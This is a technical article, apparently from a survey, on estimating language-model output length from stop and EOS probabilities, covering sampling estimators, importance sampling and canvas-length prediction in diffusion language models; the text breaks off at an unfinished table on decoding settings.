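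Changing the first token of a text can change how many tokens remain after the 200th. Liu and colleagues took reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright", replaced only that word, kept the next 199 tokens, and let the model continue. On school mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote on average 1,461 more tokens with the original opening, 525 with "First" and 419 with "To". Two texts of the same length that share their last 199 tokens can therefore continue for very different lengths. The effect was much smaller for the 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems, where "To" shortened the remaining reasoning by only about 5% and "First" by about 13%.

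The reverse experiment was also subject to survivor weighting, because replacing a short opening after 200 tokens required reasoning that began with "To" or "First" and lasted that long. Such texts existed for only 165 of the 500 mathematics problems for the smallest model. For these, changing the opening to "Okay" raised the mean remaining length from 48 tokens to 510.

Forks can also come in the middle of a text. *How Much is Left?* trained a linear formula to estimate the number of remaining tokens from a model's internal activations. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" while solving a mathematics problem, the estimate rose by 73 tokens on average, compared with a drop of about 1 at similar positions without that word. However, "Wait" appeared only 55 times in 1,287 outputs, and the formula might react to the word itself, whether or not more text follows. If the expected length does rise at "Wait",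 the first few tokens do not fully determine it, and a single fixed stop rate per text is too simple.

### What the usual shortcuts measure

The most common shortcut is to generate one greedy output and read the stop probability p at each step. These probabilities are correct for that text, but multiplying the values of (1 − p) gives the chance of getting past all those steps only if the model always chose the greedy words and left just the stopping to chance. The result is close to the real survival function when nearly all outputs share the same wording. Otherwise, a tiny change in the model's probabilities can change the estimate greatly. In the two-branch example, lowering the probability of the short opening from 0.51 to 0.49 switches the greedy output to the long branch and raises the estimate from 2 steps to 20, while the true mean rises only from 10.8 to 11.2.

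A greedy output also provides no stop probabilities for outputs that continue past the point where it ends. If the stop probability at its last step is 0.6, then 40% of the outputs that get that far continue.

Replacing the greedy output with one random sample removes the bias toward the most likely wording, but the result still depends on which text was sampled. Programs that learn to predict length from prompts have the same problem. *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of them train on one sampled length per prompt, as if each prompt had a single true length. In its experiments, training on the median or the full distribution of lengths from several outputs per prompt gave consistently better predictions.

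Another shortcut is to run the model over a text that a person wrote and record the stop probability at each position. This is a sensible test of how well the model predicts where that person stopped, which ordinary training also rewards. But the model might almost never write that text itself, in which case the text's weight w(x) is close to zero and it contributes almost nothing to the hazard.

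Using many human texts does not solve this, because the average then weights each branch by how often people choose it, rather than how often the model does. Suppose people give the long answer in the two-branch example 90% of the time, and each kind of answer ends at the rate the model predicts. Averaging the stop probabilities at each step over the human texts still running gives a mean length of 18.2 steps. That is correct for the human answers, but the model's own outputs average 11 steps.

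People also average stop probabilities by position over outputs to many different prompts. If the average at each step covers all the sampled outputs still running, it gives the hazard for that mix of prompts, meaning the chance that an output still running stops at that step. Suppose half the requests to a server are quick questions with a stop probability of 0.5 at every step, and half ask for essays with 0.05. The hazards at the first three steps are 0.275, 0.205 and 0.148. The mean length of 11 steps is right for planning the server's total load but wrong for any one request, since the quick questions average 2 steps and the essays 20. The hazard falls because the quick questions tend to finish earlier, leaving mostly essays, while each request's own stop probability stays the same.

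The average is wrong even for the mix if it includes texts that would already have stopped. This happens when someone scores documents of equal length, or samples outputs with the stop tokens forbidden, and weights every text equally. The average stop probability is then 0.275 at every step, which gives a mean length of 3.6. Ordinary sampling avoids this error because texts that tend to stop early have already dropped out in the right proportion. A plain average over the outputs still running is therefore a valid estimate of the hazard, and if all the outputs come from one prompt, it estimates the hazard for that prompt.

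## Estimators that turn stop probabilities into a length distribution

Ordinary sampling produces texts in proportion to their probability under the model, so the simplest way to estimate a length distribution is to sample outputs and count their tokens. For some questions, averaging the stop probabilities recorded along those same outputs is more precise. Stop-suppressed sampling forbids the stop tokens and then corrects the estimate for their absence. All of these methods are unbiased, meaning that their estimates average out to the true value over many repetitions. They differ in how much their estimates vary and how many tokens they require.

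### Counting lengths and averaging stop probabilities

Counting takes two steps.

1. Sample N outputs in the usual way.
2. For each step t, use the share of outputs with Y ≥ t as the estimate of P(Y ≥ t), and the share with Y = t as the estimate of P(Y = t).

If the true survival probability is S, the variance of its estimate from N outputs is S(1 − S)/N. With 100 outputs and S = 0.5, the standard error is 0.05.

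Averaging uses the same outputs but also needs the stop probabilities.

1. Sample N outputs in the usual way and record the stop probability at every step.
2. For step t, write down each output's stop probability, or 0 if the output has already ended.
3. Add up these numbers and divide by N. The result estimates P(Y = t).

This is unbiased because each text x that is still running at step t is sampled with probability w(x) and contributes p(x). The expected value is therefore the sum of w(x) × p(x) over all such x, which is P(Y = t).

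Averaging estimates the chance of one exact length much more precisely than counting does. If the hazard is a constant 0.01, an output has a 0.37% chance of stopping at exactly step 100. Most sets of 100 sampled outputs therefore contain none that stops there, and the standard error of the counting estimate is 164% of the true value. But about 37 of the 100 outputs are still running at step 100, and each adds 0.01 to the sum being averaged, so the standard error of the averaged estimate is only 13% of the true value. At any single step, averaging is never less precise than counting, because it replaces a random event (the output stops or it doesn't) with the probability of that event.

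Averaging can lose its advantage over counting when the steps are summed to estimate the chance that an output ends within t tokens. Each output then contributes the sum of its stop probabilities up to step t, which can exceed 1. At a hazard of 0.01 per token, an output that runs for 300 tokens contributes 3. The true chance of ending within 300 tokens is 95%, and with 100 outputs, averaging estimates it with a standard error of 0.083, compared with 0.022 for counting. In this example, averaging is better up to about step 125 and worse after that.

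Boyd (2024), in *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models*, derives the same estimator for events in continuous time and points out the same weakness. Because counting and averaging use the same samples, Boyd suggests computing both and choosing the one with the smaller estimated variance.

Another remedy is to estimate the hazard at each step by averaging the stop probabilities of only the outputs still running, then put these hazards into the survival product, which always stays between 0 and 1. This estimator is slightly biased in small samples because the estimated hazards are ratios of random numbers. It also gives no information about lengths beyond the longest sampled output.

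### Stop-suppressed sampling

With ordinary sampling, few outputs remain at late steps. Stop-suppressed sampling keeps every path running.

1. At each step, record the stop probability p. Set the probabilities of the stop tokens to zero and divide all the others by 1 − p.
2. Draw the next token from the rescaled probabilities, and continue to the last step of interest.
3. Give each path the weight W_t = (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_(t−1)) at step t, with W_1 = 1.
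4. Average over the paths. The mean of W_t estimates P(Y ≥ t), and the mean of W_t × p_t estimates P(Y = t).

The proof is short. Let x be a text of t − 1 tokens, and let Q(x) be the probability that the suppressed sampler writes it, which is the product of the rescaled probabilities q. As the previous section explained, w(x) is this product times the factor (1 − p) for every step, so

w(x) = W_t(x) × Q(x).

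The expected weight of a suppressed path is therefore

sum of Q(x) × W_t(x) = sum of w(x) = P(Y ≥ t).

Including the factor p(x) in each term gives P(Y = t) in the same way.

This is importance sampling, which draws from a convenient distribution and uses weights to correct for the difference from the real one. Here the weight is the probability that an output with these words would not have stopped at any earlier position.

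In the two-branch example, the first word commits an answer to a stop probability of either 0.5 or 0.05. Without stopping, half of the paths follow each style at every step. At step 3, the weights are 0.5² = 0.25 for the short style and 0.95² = 0.9025 for the long one. Their average is 0.576, which is the true share of answers still running. The estimated hazard is

(0.25 × 0.5 + 0.9025 × 0.05) / (0.25 + 0.9025) = 0.148,

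which is also correct. One path of each style is enough to give the whole distribution exactly. With more paths, the only error comes from the random split between the two styles.

For the same number of paths, suppression never has a higher variance than counting. Ordinary sampling is equivalent to following a suppressed path and tossing a biased coin at each step to decide whether the output ends there. The counting estimate varies with both the words and the coin tosses. Suppression replaces the coin tosses with their exact probabilities, so its estimate varies only with the words. In the two-branch example, the variance of the length is 272. Suppression removes the 191 that comes from the coin tosses and leaves the 81 that comes from the choice of the first word.

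### Where the method comes from

Boyd and colleagues developed this way of sampling in 2022 to answer a broader set of questions about sequences, such as when a user will next open a given app, or whether one event will happen before another. They call the first time an event occurs its hitting time. To estimate the chance that a token first appears at step K, their method forbids the token for the first K − 1 steps and then reads its probability at step K. If the forbidden tokens are those that end a sentence, the hitting time is the sentence's length.

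Sampling directly from the texts that meet the condition, in proportion to their probability under the model, would be even better. But this requires the total probability of those texts, which is the quantity we want to estimate. Restricting the choice of token one step at a time avoids this problem, but we then have to weight the paths.

Boyd's thesis gives two reasons to estimate the probability that an event happens by step t from paths where the event is prevented, rather than from paths where it is forced to happen in time. Here the event is stopping. Forcing the event requires information about each path's future, while preventing it only requires a change to the next step. Forced samples would also work for only one value of t. One set of suppressed paths gives the whole survival curve, because a path that has avoided the event for 500 steps has also avoided it for the first 100.

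Boyd and colleagues demonstrated the method on GPT-2 with the sentence-ending test from the first section, using four sentence openings. Open-ended openings gave length distributions with longer tails than simple ones did. Almost no sentence ended at the first step, because the openings needed at least one more word to be grammatical. The sixfold reduction in variance in that test is relative to plain sampling.

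A separate test with GPT-2 compared importance sampling with beam search, which keeps only the most probable continuations at each step. The test used 100 text openings from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and horizons of 3 and 4 steps. For each opening, both methods estimated the probability that a given token would first appear at the horizon. The token was the one at that position in the article. Beam search gives a lower bound on this probability because it adds up the probabilities of only the continuations it keeps. At horizon 4, with a budget on the order of a thousand model runs, the median relative error was 13% for importance sampling and 82% for beam search. At horizon 3, the errors were 11% and 51%.

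The paper also describes the drop from 82% to 13% as a sixfold reduction, but this is a reduction in error relative to beam search, so it cannot support the claim about variance relative to plain sampling. The test doesn't involve the end of a text either, and its horizon of four tokens is much shorter than most outputs. It does show that searching for the most probable texts works badly with a large vocabulary, because the probability is spread over so many continuations that the search misses most of it.

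Beam search can still help when combined with sampling. On four datasets with small vocabularies, Boyd and colleagues summed the probabilities of the most likely sequences exactly and estimated the rest with importance sampling. This hybrid had lower error than either method alone, but they did not test it on GPT-2. It may suit short lists and one-line answers, where a few outputs account for much of the probability.

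Plain sampling did worst on those four datasets. It consistently estimated zero because few or no samples contained such improbable events. With importance sampling, ten times as much compute reduced the error to about a third, as expected for independent samples.

The paper also reports that, over horizons of 4 to 15 steps, the advantage over plain sampling was largest at the short end and fell toward zero as the horizon grew. The target was the chance that a token appears at step K regardless of what came before, so the sampler did not forbid any tokens. The gain came only from using the probability at the last step instead of drawing a token there, as in the averaging method above. This does not remove the variation between the sampled texts, which grows with the horizon.

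Suppression also removes the randomness of every earlier stop, so the effect of the horizon depends on how much the stop probabilities differ between paths. Chang, Boyd and Smyth (2024), in *Probabilistic Modeling for Sequences of Sets in Continuous-Time*, applied the approach to events that involve several items at once, such as the contents of a shopping basket. On four real datasets, it was orders of magnitude more efficient than direct sampling.

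### When suppression pays for its extra tokens

Suppression works best when all paths have similar stop probabilities at each step. If these probabilities are the same on every path, even if they change from step to step, the weights are identical and the variance is zero, so a single path gives the exact distribution.

However, suppressed paths are longer than ordinary outputs, so comparing the methods at an equal number of paths unfairly favors suppression. The next table compares them on the two-branch example. It assumes that ordinary sampling also halts at the horizon, since we only need to know whether an answer gets past it.

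| Question | True chance | Variance of counting relative to suppression | Steps per suppressed path relative to ordinary sampling | Gain for the same number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs past 5 steps? | 40% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Runs past 20 steps? | 18% | 4.6 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Runs past 60 steps? | 2.3% | 42 | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| Runs past 100 steps? | 0.3% | 337 | 9.1 | 37 |

The gain grows with the horizon here because long answers are rare only due to the many chances to stop along the way. Half of all paths have the wording that leads to long answers.

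For the mean length, by contrast, counting has about half the variance of suppression for the same number of steps. Each suppressed path gives an estimate of 2 or 20 steps, with a variance of 81, compared with 272 for counting. But the sampler has to continue until the remaining weights are negligible. If it drops a path once its weight falls below 0.001, the paths average more than 70 steps, compared with 11 for an ordinary answer.

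Much of this extra text is wasted. Suppose a model finishes an answer and gives the stop token a probability of 0.98. The suppressed sampler forces it to continue, perhaps with a postscript, and the weight of the path drops to 2% of what it was. If the stop probability reaches 0.98 again, the weight drops to 0.04% of its original value. Dropping paths with very small weights avoids most of this work. With a cutoff of 0.001, the error in any survival probability is less than 0.001, which is small enough for estimating a median but too large for estimating the probability of a one-in-ten-thousand event.

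Suppression also works badly when a few unusual paths produce most of the very long outputs. Suppose one path in a thousand falls into a repetitive loop at the start and has a stop probability of 0.001 from then on, while all the others have 0.05. About 6 outputs in 10,000 run past 500 steps, nearly all of them loops. A set of 100 suppressed paths has a 90% chance of containing no loops, in which case its estimate of that fraction is about 80 million times too small. The 100 paths would then all have the same weight, so the usual standard error would be zero despite the large error.

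Even in the long run, suppression helps little in this case. Its variance per path is only 39% lower than that of counting, while each path takes 500 steps instead of about 20. The rare event is entering the loop, and forbidding stops does not make that more likely.

### The potential estimator

One can use stop probabilities to estimate a mean length without generating any extra text. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* gives a general method for estimating the average of any quantity that depends on the finished text. It uses a potential, a function that assigns a number to every unfinished text. The final quantity equals the potential of the empty text plus the change in potential at each token, including a last change at the stop token that brings the total to the right value. The method replaces each change with its average over all possible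 next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, which leaves the expected total the same.

To apply this to length, let the final quantity be the number of visible tokens, and let the potential be the number written so far. An ordinary token raises the potential by 1, and the stop token leaves it unchanged. The average change at a step with stop probability p is therefore 1 − p, and each sampled output gives the estimate

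(1 − p_1) + (1 − p_2) + … + (1 − p_Y).

The sum includes the last step, where the program drew the stop token. The estimate is for the number of visible tokens, Y − 1, so adding 1 gives an estimate of the mean of Y.

With a constant stop probability of 0.01, the sum is 0.99 × Y, so its variance is about 2% lower than that of Y (0.99² ≈ 0.98). This figure comes from the formula, since the paper reports no experiments on length. The reduction is larger when stops are more likely. If a list has a 20% chance of ending after each item, the same formula applied to items lowers the variance by 36%.

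A potential can also increase the variance, and the paper gives an example with two possible texts in which one raises it from zero. This cannot happen with the length formula if outputs are certain to end. For any sequence of words, each further step adds at most 1 to the estimate, so the estimate cannot vary more than the length, and both have the same mean.

A better correction uses the sum of the stop probabilities along an output. Averaged over all outputs, this sum is exactly 1, because it adds up P(Y = t) over all steps. An output with a sum of 3 has survived an unusual number of chances to stop, so its length probably overstates the mean. Write

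D = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_Y − 1.

Since D averages zero, subtracting any fixed multiple of it from Y leaves the mean unchanged. The corrected length is Y − α × D, and α = 1 gives the estimator above, including the extra 1. The paper calls this the control-variate form and shows that the best α is the covariance of Y and D divided by the variance of D.

The choice of α makes a great difference for length. At a constant stop probability of 0.01, the best value is 100, and the corrected length is

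Y − 100 × (0.01 × Y − 1) = 100

for every output, so the variance falls to zero. In the two-branch example, α = 1 lowers the variance from 272 to 253, while the best value, about 13.8, lowers it to 134. That is as good as doubling the number of samples, and it costs no extra tokens. These results are derivations too, but the paper's experiments contain a milder case of the same thing. For two of the gradients it estimated (the quantities used to adjust a model during training), α = 1 lowered the variance by only 2–3%. The fitted values were about 5 and 11, and they lowered it by 9% and 14%.

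One has to estimate α from the samples, and correcting those same samples with it can introduce a small bias. The paper avoids this by splitting the samples into groups and correcting each group with an α fitted on the others.

The ideal potential is the expected final value given the text so far. For length, this is the number of tokens written plus the expected number still to come. It gives zero variance, but computing it would require already knowing the answer. A program that predicts the remaining length could approximate it. However, the estimator needs the potential after every possible next token, so a predictor that uses the model's internal activations requires running the model once for each candidate. A guess based only on the number of tokens written so far avoids these extra runs.

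A well-chosen potential can justify the extra effort. The word-count test in which next-token probabilities saved less than 1% used a potential that counted only the words already written. The potential in the paper's main experiment also included the chance that a phrase would be completed once it could begin. With that potential, estimating a phrase's frequency in GPT-2's output took at most 1.3% of the computing that counting would take, for half of the phrases where the comparison was reliable. Learned potentials lowered the variance by about 12% for an event that is harder to predict, a text's readability score falling in a given range.

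### Choosing an estimator

For estimating mean length, ordinary samples with the fitted correction are usually the best choice. Every output contributes its full length, and the model generates no text past the natural ending. Without stop probabilities, the plain average of the sampled lengths is still unbiased. If some outputs reach a token limit, the estimate is for the mean of lengths capped at that limit.

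Counting is often good enough for estimating the median length. With 100 outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the median runs from roughly the 40th to the 60th shortest output, however long the longest outputs are. Suppression can be more precise if the paths have similar stop probabilities, and it only has to run until the average weight drops below one half. At a constant hazard of 0.01, a single path of 69 tokens gives the median.

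Suppression works well for short horizons, such as when estimating whether a list will end within three items. Few outputs would have ended by then, so keeping them all running takes little extra computation. Averaging is the natural choice for someone who already has ordinary outputs with recorded stop probabilities, provided that the sum of the stop probabilities up to the horizon is well below 1.

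Suppression can estimate the probability of rare long outputs with far less compute than any other method, but it can also miss those outputs entirely. If one path out of 200 supplies half of the total weight at the horizon, the estimate depends heavily on that path, and many more paths are needed. Even when the weight is evenly divided, there may be a rare loop that none of the paths entered. The best way to check for this is to compare the estimate with a large collection of ordinary outputs to the same prompt, made with the same decoding settings. If six out of 10,000 ordinary outputs run past 500 tokens and the suppressed estimate predicts none, the estimate has missed a kind of text that the model writes.

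## Predicting length before any text is written: stop probabilities in diffusion language models

A left-to-right model gives a stop probability only for the text it has so far, so the estimators described above all need sampled text. A masked diffusion language model gives an EOS probability for every output position before it generates any text. One forward pass is therefore enough to estimate the length, but the right formula depends on what followed the end of a text in the model's training data.

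### A canvas of blanks

A masked diffusion model starts with the prompt followed by a fixed number of blanks, called the canvas. A well-known example is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. The model trains on texts with a random share of their tokens hidden, and learns to predict those tokens from the visible ones. It can use the text on both sides of a blank, whereas a left-to-right model uses only the text before it.

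To write an answer, the program runs the model on the prompt and the canvas. Each run gives the probability of every possible token at every blank. The program fills some of the blanks, usually those where the model is most confident, and runs the model again on the updated canvas. With 512 blanks and 256 runs, it fills two blanks per run. Once the canvas is full, the program removes the EOS tokens.

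Someone has to choose the size of the canvas in advance. *ρ-EOS* (Yang, Jiang and Shao, 2026) reports that LLaDA-Instruct, the version tuned to follow instructions, solved 47.9% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with a canvas of 64 blanks and 83.9% with 1,024. The larger canvas took 47 times as long.

### Survival-guided length control

Kobyzev and colleagues choose a canvas size for each prompt by treating the EOS probabilities as hazards.

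1. Put 1,024 blanks after the prompt and run the model once.
2. Read the EOS probability p_k at each blank k.
3. Use p_k as the hazard h_k.
4. Multiply the values of (1 − h_k) to get the survival function.
5. Add up the survival function to get the mean length, and round it up.
6. Start again with a canvas of that size and write the answer in the usual way.

The method needs no training and only one extra run of the model.

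The third step relies on Kobyzev and colleagues' assumption that, given the prompt, the positions are independent. They need it because, on a blank canvas, the model has no information about whether the text has already ended, so an EOS probability is not automatically a hazard. If the positions are independent, learning that positions 1 to 99 do not hold EOS would not change the EOS probability at position 100, so that probability would equal the hazard.

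### Speed and accuracy

Kobyzev and colleagues tested the method on LLaDA-8B-Base and Dream-7B-Base, two diffusion models without instruction tuning. They compared it with filling the full canvas of 1,024 tokens. The benchmarks covered varied reasoning tasks (BBH), mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH) and programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP). The table gives the speedups and the mean predicted lengths, with their standard deviations across prompts.

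| Benchmark | LLaDA speedup | Dream speedup | LLaDA predicted length | Dream predicted length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 5.2× | 5.4× | 537 ± 204 | 482 ± 176 |
| GSM8K | 5.2× | 6.6× | 278 ± 29 | 270 ± 52 |
| MATH | 3.3× | 4.0× | 498 ± 64 | 390 ± 62 |
| HumanEval | 6.0× | 3.2× | 382 ± 57 | 396 ± 107 |
| MBPP | 3.1× | 3.9× | 495 ± 44 | 378 ± 95 |

Accuracy stayed within the reported deviations in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was LLaDA on BBH, where accuracy rose from 49.5% to 51.8% and the deviation was 0.6 points.

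The researchers also gave every prompt in a benchmark the same canvas length, the average of the predicted lengths. This lowered accuracy on BBH by 3.2 points for LLaDA and 2.7 for Dream, several times the reported deviations. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 2.8 and 2.6 points, with a deviation of 1.8, and any drops on the other benchmarks were smaller than the deviations. The predictions therefore contain some information about individual prompts, at least on BBH, where the tasks differ most.

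These experiments measured speed and accuracy but did not compare the predictions with a distribution of actual lengths. Accuracy is a weak check on a length estimate. When Nie and colleagues cut LLaDA-8B-Base's canvas from 1,024 tokens to 256, its accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 65.9% to 62.5%. On MBPP, Yang and colleagues found that LLaDA-Instruct wrote 335 tokens on average with a 1,024-token canvas. With a 256-token canvas, accuracy fell by less than a point because the model wrote shorter answers. An estimate that is much too low can therefore speed up decoding with little loss of accuracy.

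Their results also show that a diffusion model's length distribution for a prompt depends on the number of blanks in the canvas. On HumanEval, the average answer grew from 462 tokens with 512 blanks to 691 with 2,048.

### What an EOS probability on a blank canvas means

Suppose that an answer is either 10 or 100 tokens long, including the first EOS, with equal chance. The mean is 55 tokens.

If training fills the space after an answer with more EOS tokens, position 50 holds EOS whenever the answer ended at position 10. The EOS probability at position 50 is then 0.5, even though no answer ends there. In general,

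p_k = P(Y ≤ k),

which is the chance of having ended by position k. The hazard formula treats each of these probabilities as a new chance to stop. Its survival function is 1 for the first ten positions, followed by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which adds up to about 11 tokens, a fifth of the true mean.

The chance of reaching position k is 1 − p_(k−1), with p_0 = 0, so the mean length is 10 × 1 + 90 × 0.5 = 55. Multiplying probabilities across positions would be wrong here because it assumes independence, and an EOS at one position guarantees an EOS at every later position.

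The EOS probability means something different with other kinds of training data. If a single EOS is followed by a different padding token, p_k is the chance that the text ends exactly at k. If it is followed by another text, p_k is the chance that any text, the first or a later one, ends at k. The next table applies the hazard formula to the same example in all three cases, with a canvas of 1,024 tokens.

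| What follows the first EOS | EOS probabilities | Mean from the hazard formula |
|---|---|---|
| More EOS tokens | 0.5 at positions 10 to 99, then 1 | 11 |
| A different padding token | 0.5 at position 10 and 0.5 at position 100 | 286 |
| More answers of the same kind | 0.5 at 10, 0.25 at 20, 0.125 at 30, and so on, rising again to 0.5 at 100 | 45 |

The formula gives 286 in the second row because it counts a quarter of all answers as running to the end of the canvas, although every answer ends by position 100. In the third case, the formula would be exact if every position had the same chance of holding EOS regardless of the other tokens. Lengths would then follow the geometric distribution.

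The size of the error depends on how much the lengths vary. If all answers to a prompt had the same length, the EOS probability would jump from 0 to 1 at that length, and the hazard formula would give the right length even with EOS padding. If the lengths instead followed a bell curve with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 30, the formula would give about 150.

Two experiments support the cumulative reading for models trained with padding. In *VoidPadding*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tuned LLaDA-8B-Base on answers padded with EOS and ran it on blank canvases. At each position up to 1,024, the average EOS probability closely matched the share of training answers that had ended by then. This is an average over many prompts, so the probabilities could still be wrong for individual prompts.

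The other experiment used individual prompts. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes a request to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one step, the diffusion model DiffusionGemma assigned padding a probability of nearly 100% at every position beyond 55, and the finished answer had 50 tokens. The study estimated the mean length by adding up 1 − p over all positions, where p is the probability of padding at each one. This estimate predicted the final length well across prompts that requested different numbers of sentences.

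### Padding in LLaDA and Dream

The cumulative reading does not apply to LLaDA-8B-Base, the LLaDA model in the main experiments, because Nie and colleagues trained it without EOS padding. They did use EOS padding when they trained LLaDA-Instruct. In an example from LLaDA's *Guidelines*, ten EOS tokens follow the answer "Paris." to make it as long as another answer in the same batch. The model had to predict this padding along with the rest of the answer.

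The base model is probably closest to the case where another text follows. LLaDA was pretrained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, many of them containing cut-off text, and developers commonly put several documents in one sequence. The hazard formula is still an approximation in this case, but the error may be much smaller than with EOS padding.

The formula can also produce a plausible length when the model's probabilities give little indication of where the answer will end. An EOS probability of 0.35% at all 1,024 positions gives a mean of 278 tokens, the same as the average prediction for LLaDA on GSM8K. A reasonable average is therefore not enough to validate the method, although LLaDA's own probabilities may not have been flat.

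It is unclear whether the objection applies to Dream-7B-Base. *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model on 580 billion tokens, starting from the weights of Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model, but the paper's main text does not mention padding. Later versions of Dream do use padding. *Dimple* (2025), which describes a related model for images and text, reports that Dream fills any unused space in an answer with padding tokens. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Dream-Coder 7B* that their programming model produced padding too early at high temperatures, so they lowered the probability of padding during generation.

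Plotting the EOS and padding probabilities against position is a simple way to check any of these models. If a probability climbs towards 1 and stays there, it is cumulative. If the EOS probabilities add up to about 1 over a long canvas, each is probably the chance that the text ends at that position. A sum well above 1 without a climb towards 1 suggests that the model is predicting several texts in a row.

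### How the probabilities change during writing

With EOS padding, the model is usually most confident about the end of a long canvas, so the program may fill those positions with EOS first. This makes EOS more likely at earlier positions. Suppose 50% of answers have ended by position 200 and 30% by position 150. On a blank canvas, the EOS probability at position 150 is 0.3. Once the program has written EOS from position 200 onwards, only the answers that end by then remain possible, and the probability rises to 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. EOS is now the most likely token at position 150, even though 70% of all answers continue past it.

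Liu and colleagues showed that this can greatly lower accuracy. LLaDA-Instruct solved only 28.4% of GSM8K problems when it could fill 512 blanks in any order. When they forbade EOS, its first answer was correct 70.7% of the time. *Rainbow Padding* (2025) describes the same failure, in which a longer canvas leads to shorter answers. A common remedy is to fill the canvas in blocks from left to right. In a separate test by Nie and colleagues, using blocks of 32 tokens raised accuracy from 12.9% to 73.8%.

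The safest length estimate for a model trained with EOS padding therefore comes from the first run, before the program has filled any blanks. Kobyzev and colleagues repeated their estimate after up to ten steps, and the average changed by less than 10 tokens on every benchmark. However, they used LLaDA-8B-Base, which was trained without EOS padding.

Even a length prediction from the first run can depend on the size of the canvas. *Diffusion Language Models Are Natively Length-Aware* (2026) presents a method that shortens the canvas using the EOS probabilities from one run. The method predicted similar lengths for different starting sizes on three benchmarks, but on GSM8K its predictions changed markedly, especially with 256 or 4,096 blanks.

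### Adjusting the canvas until the answer fits

*Beyond Fixed* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents DAEDAL, a method that starts with a short canvas and lengthens it. DAEDAL runs the model once and averages the EOS probabilities in a window at the end of the canvas. If the average is below a threshold, it adds blanks and tries again. While writing, if EOS confidence at the end is still low, it can also replace a single blank with several where the model's prediction is very uncertain.

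Li and colleagues tested the idea by giving LLaDA-Instruct canvases of 128 blanks. EOS probabilities at the end of the canvas were higher for problems the model could solve within 128 tokens than for those that needed a much longer canvas.

Under the cumulative reading, the EOS probability at the end of the canvas is the chance that the answer fits, so DAEDAL's rule with a threshold of 0.9 picks a canvas large enough for about 90% of answers. That is often a better target than the mean length. If half the answers have 10 tokens and half have 100, the mean is 55, but a 55-token canvas is too short for half of them.

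Kobyzev and colleagues compared their survival method with DAEDAL on the Instruct versions of LLaDA and Dream. The survival method was between 1.4 and 3.6 times as fast, with similar accuracy. On GSM8K, LLaDA took 89 seconds per problem with the full canvas, 28 with DAEDAL and 14 with the survival method. The survival method is faster partly because it needs only one extra run. But LLaDA-Instruct was trained with EOS padding, so the hazard formula probably gives lengths that are too short, which would also save time.

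They did not use DAEDAL on the base models because EOS often did not become the most likely token early enough for a threshold to work. Their formula can use small EOS probabilities, but it is sensitive to errors in them.

Yang and colleagues' method, ρ-EOS, can shorten the canvas as well as lengthen it. At each step, it calculates the share of remaining blanks where EOS is the most likely token. It adds blanks when this share is low and removes some when it is high. On GSM8K, one version reached 84.2% accuracy in 823 seconds, compared with 84.6% in 1,090 seconds for DAEDAL. The method does not estimate a distribution of lengths, and its thresholds do not correspond to fixed percentiles because the share changes as the canvas fills.

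EOS probabilities are of little use for estimating how much text is needed to fill a gap in the middle of a passage. *Diffusion LMs Can Approximate Optimal Infilling Lengths Implicitly* (2026) instead compares the model's confidence for gaps of different lengths, after correcting for the way confidence tends to fall as the gap grows. *Improving Variable-Length Generation in Diffusion Language Models via Length Regularization* (2026) makes a similar correction based on the logarithm of the length. *Predict, Don't Iterate* (2026) trains a small separate network to predict the length directly.

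### Separate tokens for ending and padding

Liu and colleagues removed the ambiguity by training models with a single EOS after each answer and a new token, VOID, in the remaining space. The program never writes VOID, but it uses the VOID probabilities at the end of the canvas to decide whether to add another block of blanks. With this training, LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K stayed at about 78% even when it filled all 512 blanks as one block.

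With separate tokens, one can also calculate the true hazards from a blank canvas, although Liu and colleagues did not do this. Write e_k for the EOS probability at position k and v_k for the VOID probability. If both are accurate, e_k is the chance of ending exactly at k and v_k is the chance of having ended earlier, so

h_k = e_k / (1 − v_k).

In the example with 10 or 100 tokens, the hazard at position 10 is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5. At position 100, v_k is 0.5 because half of the answers have already ended, so the hazard is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. Putting these hazards into the survival product gives the correct mean of 55, without assuming that the positions are independent.

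## How decoding settings change the chance of stopping

The model's own probabilities describe output lengths only if the sampling program draws tokens from them unchanged, as in plain sampling at temperature 1. Most programs adjust the probabilities first, usually to keep unlikely tokens out of the text. Every such adjustment changes the stop probability and can make it much larger, much smaller or zero.

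### What each setting does

Write p(v) for the model's probability of token v after a given text. A temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / [sum over all tokens u of p(u)^(1/T)].

Temperatures below 1 favour the tokens that were already likely, and temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even.

Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, goes down the list from the most probable token until the total reaches a chosen share, such as 0.95, and drops the rest. Min-p keeps every token that has at least a chosen fraction of the top token's probability. If the kept tokens have a total probability of K, each of them ends up with

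p(v) / K,

and every other token with 0. Greedy decoding keeps a single token, so the stop probability is 1 if a stop token is the most probable token and 0 otherwise.

A minimum-length setting keeps the stop token's probability at 0 until the output is long enough, and rescales the probabilities of the other tokens. Stop-suppressed sampling adjusts the probabilities in the same way, but also uses weights to correct for the change.

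If there are several stop tokens, the program has to apply the decoding settings to each one before adding up their probabilities. Two stop tokens with probabilities of 0.02 lose more total probability at a low temperature than one token with 0.04, and truncation can remove many stop tokens that are individually unlikely but have a large total probability.

### One step with four possible tokens

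Suppose a model has four possible next tokens, with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.11 and 0.04, and the last is EOS. The table below shows the EOS probability under different decoding settings, and the mean number of steps until EOS if every step had these same probabilities.

| Setting | EOS probability | Mean number of steps |
|---|---|---|
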